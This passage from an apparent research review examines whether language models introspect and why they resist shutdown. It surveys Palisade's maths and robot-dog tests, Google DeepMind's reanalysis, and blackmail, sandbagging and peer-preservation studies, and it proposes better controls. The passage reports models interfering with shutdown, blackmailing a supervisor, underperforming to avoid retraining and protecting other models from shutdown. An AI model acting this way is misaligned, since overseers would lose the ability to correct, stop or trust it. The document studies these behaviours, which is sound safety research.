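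A model that correctly detects an injection may still not be introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models can detect injections but ask whether the models represent their own states or only react to something irregular. The same question applies to a robot's prediction error. The difference may not matter for a simple alarm, but an agent that wanted to repair or alter a particular part would need to know more than that something was unusual.

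Other tests have found no clear evidence of detection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compared models' reports after real and sham interventions. None of the eight openly available models did convincingly better on the real ones. A model trained to report the intervention gave a strong signal, so the test could detect the ability. But the software could not score some models' answers because of their format, which left gaps in the results.

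The evidence on the most capable current models is thin. Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and Lindsey found signs that introspection improves with general capability, although the trend was uneven. In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller repeated the experiments on a wide range of models, called the results "fairly messy", and argued that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. Only the companies that make the models most likely to have this ability can test them this way, so those companies would have to show that their models differ from the open ones.

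### Sensing, looking up and tampering

A language model can describe its machinery in detail and still be unable to sense that machinery's condition. Izawa and colleagues mention the risk that an attacker could quantize a model in a way that weakens its safety training. Asking the model whether anything was wrong would probably not reveal the change. Developers would need to compare the stored weights with a trusted copy or run the model on standard tests.

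One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can detect tampering. The experimenters inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When they also added the word's concept to the activations from just before the word, the model tended to accept it as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, so anyone who could edit both the text and the activations could mislead it.

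Models' poor ability to detect changes to themselves could also protect safety tests. A model that could tell when researchers had quantized or steered it might behave differently during those tests, for instance by deliberately underperforming. Most models cannot detect such changes reliably without special training. But Rivera and Africa's results show that researchers cannot safely assume a model with that training will miss them, and ordinary training might produce the same ability by accident.

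A model's poor sensing of its own machinery gives limited protection against tampering by the model itself, because it can infer most of what it would need to know to plan the tampering from its inputs. A model that can run commands can read in a configuration file that its weights are stored in 4 bits each, without having to sense this. It can also learn from a file or an instruction that someone is about to shut it down, and its training text may already describe the command that would prevent the shutdown.

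Internal access would matter more after a change. A model that edited its own weights could not rely on an internal sense to tell whether the edit had damaged it. It could benchmark the new version, as its developers would, but a damaged model might misread the results.

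## Shutdown tests with language models and a robot

A language model can learn from a written warning that it is about to be shut down, without sensing anything about its own hardware. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models such a warning partway through a simple task. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working.

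### An unfinished set of maths problems

The three researchers carried out the tests at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They gave each model a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, the model received a notice that using the command again would shut down the computer it was working on. It could use the command anyway and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. Over more than 100,000 trials, the researchers varied the model and the wording and placement of the instructions.

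Resistance to shutdown varied widely between models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical assessment published in June, gives rates of 88% to 95% for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, when they had no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included one, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

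Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the whole conversation, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues had expected models to give the system prompt at least as much weight. The highest rate of interference despite an explicit instruction was 97%, with a confidence interval of 96% to 98%. The interval is narrow because the researchers ran many trials with the same prompt, and it does not indicate how the model would respond to a different one.

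Most of the thirteen models rarely or never interfered with the shutdown when explicitly told to allow it. In the group's first trials, in 2025, Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never interfered, with or without the instruction.

### A robot dog and a red button

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* of February 2026 describes a similar test with a physical robot. A language model steered a robot dog on a patrol of a room, which it saw through the dog's camera. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down at the next action. After a person pressed the button in view of the camera, the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials.

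Ten trials are too few to compare the two settings, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown had a clearer effect. Palisade Research reports that it lowered the rate in simulation to 2 out of 100.

The button stopped the dog but not the computer that runs the language model. Even a model that represented the dog only as a tool for patrolling would have had a reason to keep the dog running.

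### A drive to finish the task

At least four explanations fit the basic result, and they predict different responses to changes in the experiment. The simplest is that models tend strongly to finish whatever task they are given. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, which rewards finishing.

If this is right, a model should allow a shutdown when it has nothing to lose by it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* by asking models to shut down only after they had submitted their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 trials, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs.

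A reader of Palisade's 2025 results ran another variation, in which the instructions described the test as a scored task. Once the model received a shutdown warning, it would earn points for the shutdown itself. Under these instructions, o3, o4-mini and a coding model interfered in at most 1 trial in 100. This suggests that the models were pursuing whatever they took to be the scored task. Palisade's researchers also think that something like a drive to finish the task explains much of the behaviour, and they have said that they never attributed it to a general wish to survive.

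However, a drive to finish assigned tasks does not explain every case of shutdown resistance. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by Yujin Potter and colleagues, tested eight models on jobs such as evaluating another AI model. Without being asked, the models sometimes protected that other model from shutdown, even when this interfered with the job.

The explanation is also less reassuring than it may sound, because the cleaning robot had no drive to survive either, and it still disabled its switch to save hours of cleaning.

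### Ambiguous instructions

A second explanation is that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and weren't clearly told which took priority. Google DeepMind's team rebuilt the experiment from Palisade's published transcripts and changed the instructions step by step. They counted a trial as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the problem that would trigger the shutdown.

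| What Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions contained | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown might come, and an instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown given priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with the news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

The strict measure counts sabotage, but it also counts a model that tries to save its work or submit its answers early, so the 93% of trials that failed in the first row were not all sabotage. In the third row, the new instructions changed the priority and also told the model to keep requesting problems. The team had noticed that the model sometimes did nothing, apparently to accept the shutdown. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply.

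Each 100% figure comes from 1,000 trials, so a true failure rate above about 0.3% is unlikely for that wording. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication that used Palisade's code with o4-mini. The model interfered in about 15 of 100 trials with one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

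The reanalysis did not include Grok 4, the model that resisted most persistently in Palisade's tests. In its version of the experiment, Google DeepMind's team found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own. Stating priorities clearly therefore removes most of the resistance, but the effect still depends on the exact wording.

Gerson and Aditya found the same pattern in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. In their test, a model could avoid retraining by scoring 50% or less in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored low in about 60% of trials. In its reasoning, it often interpreted the stated aim, which was to find out whether it could be deployed, as a request to underperform. Two rewordings cut the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%, and o3's rate fell from 31.6% to zero. But both rewordings also marked the passage about retraining as not meant for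 the model, so they may have made the threat less prominent as well as the instructions clearer. The researchers are less confident about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, one reader disputed that ambiguity explained the behaviour. The reader argued that a model might reason that avoiding shutdown helps with its task, yet give more weight to an explicit instruction. Clarifying the instruction would then remove the behaviour but not the reasoning, which could reappear in situations that no instruction covers. A member of the team replied that reasoning about the immediate task was enough to explain everything they had observed, and that the experiment gave no evidence of a more general tendency. The two agreed about the data but disagreed about whether to expect the same reasoning across many other tasks, which a single set-up cannot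 settle.

### Self-preservation

If models valued their own continued operation for its own sake, they should resist more when shutdown would be permanent. In Palisade's 2025 trials, interference rose substantially in every model tested when the researchers added a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model and that it would never run again. In Google DeepMind's version, a threat to wipe and replace the model had no effect, but the instructions had already given shutdown priority. One possible explanation for both results is that such threats influence a model only when its instructions don't settle whether shutdown takes priority. Palisade's warning was also implausible, and the models may have recognised it as fiction.

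In experiments by Anthropic in 2025, Claude 4 read a fictional company's emails and learned that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Uuk and colleagues count the study as weak evidence for self-preservation. They point out that the scenario made harmful action the only way for the model to protect its goal, so the test may have measured problem-solving instead. They also note that the tests in their review all used acute threats, and none looked for subtler behaviour, such as a model gradually acquiring resources or hiding its abilities.

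*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* later repeated those experiments and included newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never took the harmful action. Gemini 3 Pro took it most often and tended to treat the scenarios as puzzles. Warnings against causing harm made little difference, but a detailed ranking of the model's goals substantially reduced harmful actions. Claude usually recognised in its reasoning that it was being tested, so it may behave worse in real situations.

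*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in 11 environments, varying 12 features of the environments independently. Six features were strategic, meaning that they changed what a goal-directed system would gain by misbehaving. These included threats to the model's continued operation. The other six covered things like the date and the wording of instructions. Each group accounted for roughly half of the changes in behaviour.

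The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that the two strategic features with the strongest effects were giving the model an explicit goal and implying that people had different aims. Each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. The threat to the model's continued operation was not one of the two. These results support the view that models respond to incentives more than the view that they have a separate drive to survive.

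### Role-play learned from text

Language models are trained on many stories in which an AI fights to stay switched on. A prompt that resembles one of these stories might lead a model to continue it and resist shutdown as the AI character would.

Training on text can produce the behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on single answers that defended its continued operation, citing losses such as accumulated context and unfinished work. In later conversations about shutdown or replacement, the model argued for being kept. One conversation, in which it played a university help-desk assistant, scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model neither refused nor deceived anyone. The experiment does not show that ordinary models acquired the behaviour in this way.

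Later training may also contribute. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human ratings. If stories in the original training text were the only cause, this later training should not have strengthened the preference.

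Palisade's researchers replaced the phrase "allow yourself to be shut down", which is reminiscent of science fiction, with an instruction to allow the machine to be shut down. Interference fell in o3 but not in the other models, which gives only limited support to the idea that the models were role-playing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the Google DeepMind experiment adds a little more support. It considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the trials in which it failed to comply at once, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after an advance warning.

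The clearest evidence that an assigned role can change a model's choices comes from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with one that had slightly better test scores. Each model answered twice with the same scores, once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when assigned that role but replacing it when assigned the role of the replacement.

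Of the 23 models, 13 reversed their advice in this way in more than 40% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. In the role of the current system, models often cited switching costs that they dismissed in the role of the replacement. When they compared the two systems as outsiders, their answers were closer to those they gave as the replacement, which suggests that most of the bias came from defending the current system.

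Neither role described the machinery actually running the model. The bias depended on a sentence in the prompt, and the same model could defend either system within minutes. A low rate of bias does not necessarily show good judgement. In a test with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often accepted replacement by models with weaker results.

### How much the tests support

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that this is strong evidence that future systems would resist when their actions could lead to a catastrophe. Thorstad gives four reasons: Palisade's task involved no serious harm, one study of one task is a weak basis for a broad conclusion, the resistance came largely from Grok 4, and it disappeared with clearer instructions in Google DeepMind's reanalysis.

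The first two reasons are sound, though later experiments with other tasks have weakened the second. The last two are less convincing together. Grok 4 may be the exception among thirteen models, but nobody at Google DeepMind tried the clarified instructions on it. And when given no instruction about shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. People may forget to include such an instruction in ordinary use. Thorstad does recommend making shutdown requests clear and explaining the reasons for them.

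These experiments do not include the strongest models of late 2026, and the results for somewhat older models show no simple trend with capability. Järviniemi and colleagues found that strategic features did not generally become more or less important as models improved, although more capable models seemed somewhat more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's.

### A button that stops a different machine

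Palisade's tests gave the model most of what it needed to meet the four conditions for planned tampering. The notice identified the shutdown and connected it to the computer the model was using. The model had enough access to interfere, and it had something to gain because its task was unfinished. It did not need a self-model built from observations of its own substrate. The robot-dog test was similar, because a label linked the button to the dog.

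Resisting shutdown is even weaker evidence of a self-model because models can also resist shutdowns that don't involve their own machinery. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, models protected another AI model from shutdown in up to 99% of trials, depending on the task and on how well the two had worked together. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication and extension, confirmed the effect of a good working relationship in most scenarios. When the threatened AI was replaced with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, the four models tested protected the employee about as often.

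A better experiment would vary what the button stops independently of what happens to the task. The table shows what two of the explanations predict, assuming the instructions don't determine the agent's behavior.

| What the button stops | Effect on the task | If the model only wants to finish | If the model only protects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own computer | Task ends | Interferes | Interferes |
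| Its own computer | Another program finishes the task | Complies | Interferes |
| A different machine | Task ends | Interferes | Complies |
| A different machine | None | Complies | Complies |

Palisade's maths test corresponds to the first row, where the two explanations make the same prediction. Google DeepMind's test of shutdown after a completed task is close to the second row, and the models always complied, which is evidence against self-preservation. The different machine should be something like a water pump rather than a computer running another AI, because models may protect other AIs for separate reasons.

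This control would still not show whether a model can discover the link on its own, because the experimenters would have to tell it what each button does. To test that, they could install two unlabelled buttons, one that briefly pauses the model's computer and one that pauses the pump. The model would receive a record of when people had pressed each button, along with the computer's clock readings and the pump's flow. If it later interfered only with the button whose presses matched the gaps in the clock readings, it would have inferred the link from evidence about the computer it runs on. A second group of models should receive clock readings from an unrelated computer, to check that the choice depends on readings from the model's own computer.

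The experimenters could then add false labels, so that the button marked as stopping the model actually stopped the pump. A model that relied on the label would protect the wrong button.
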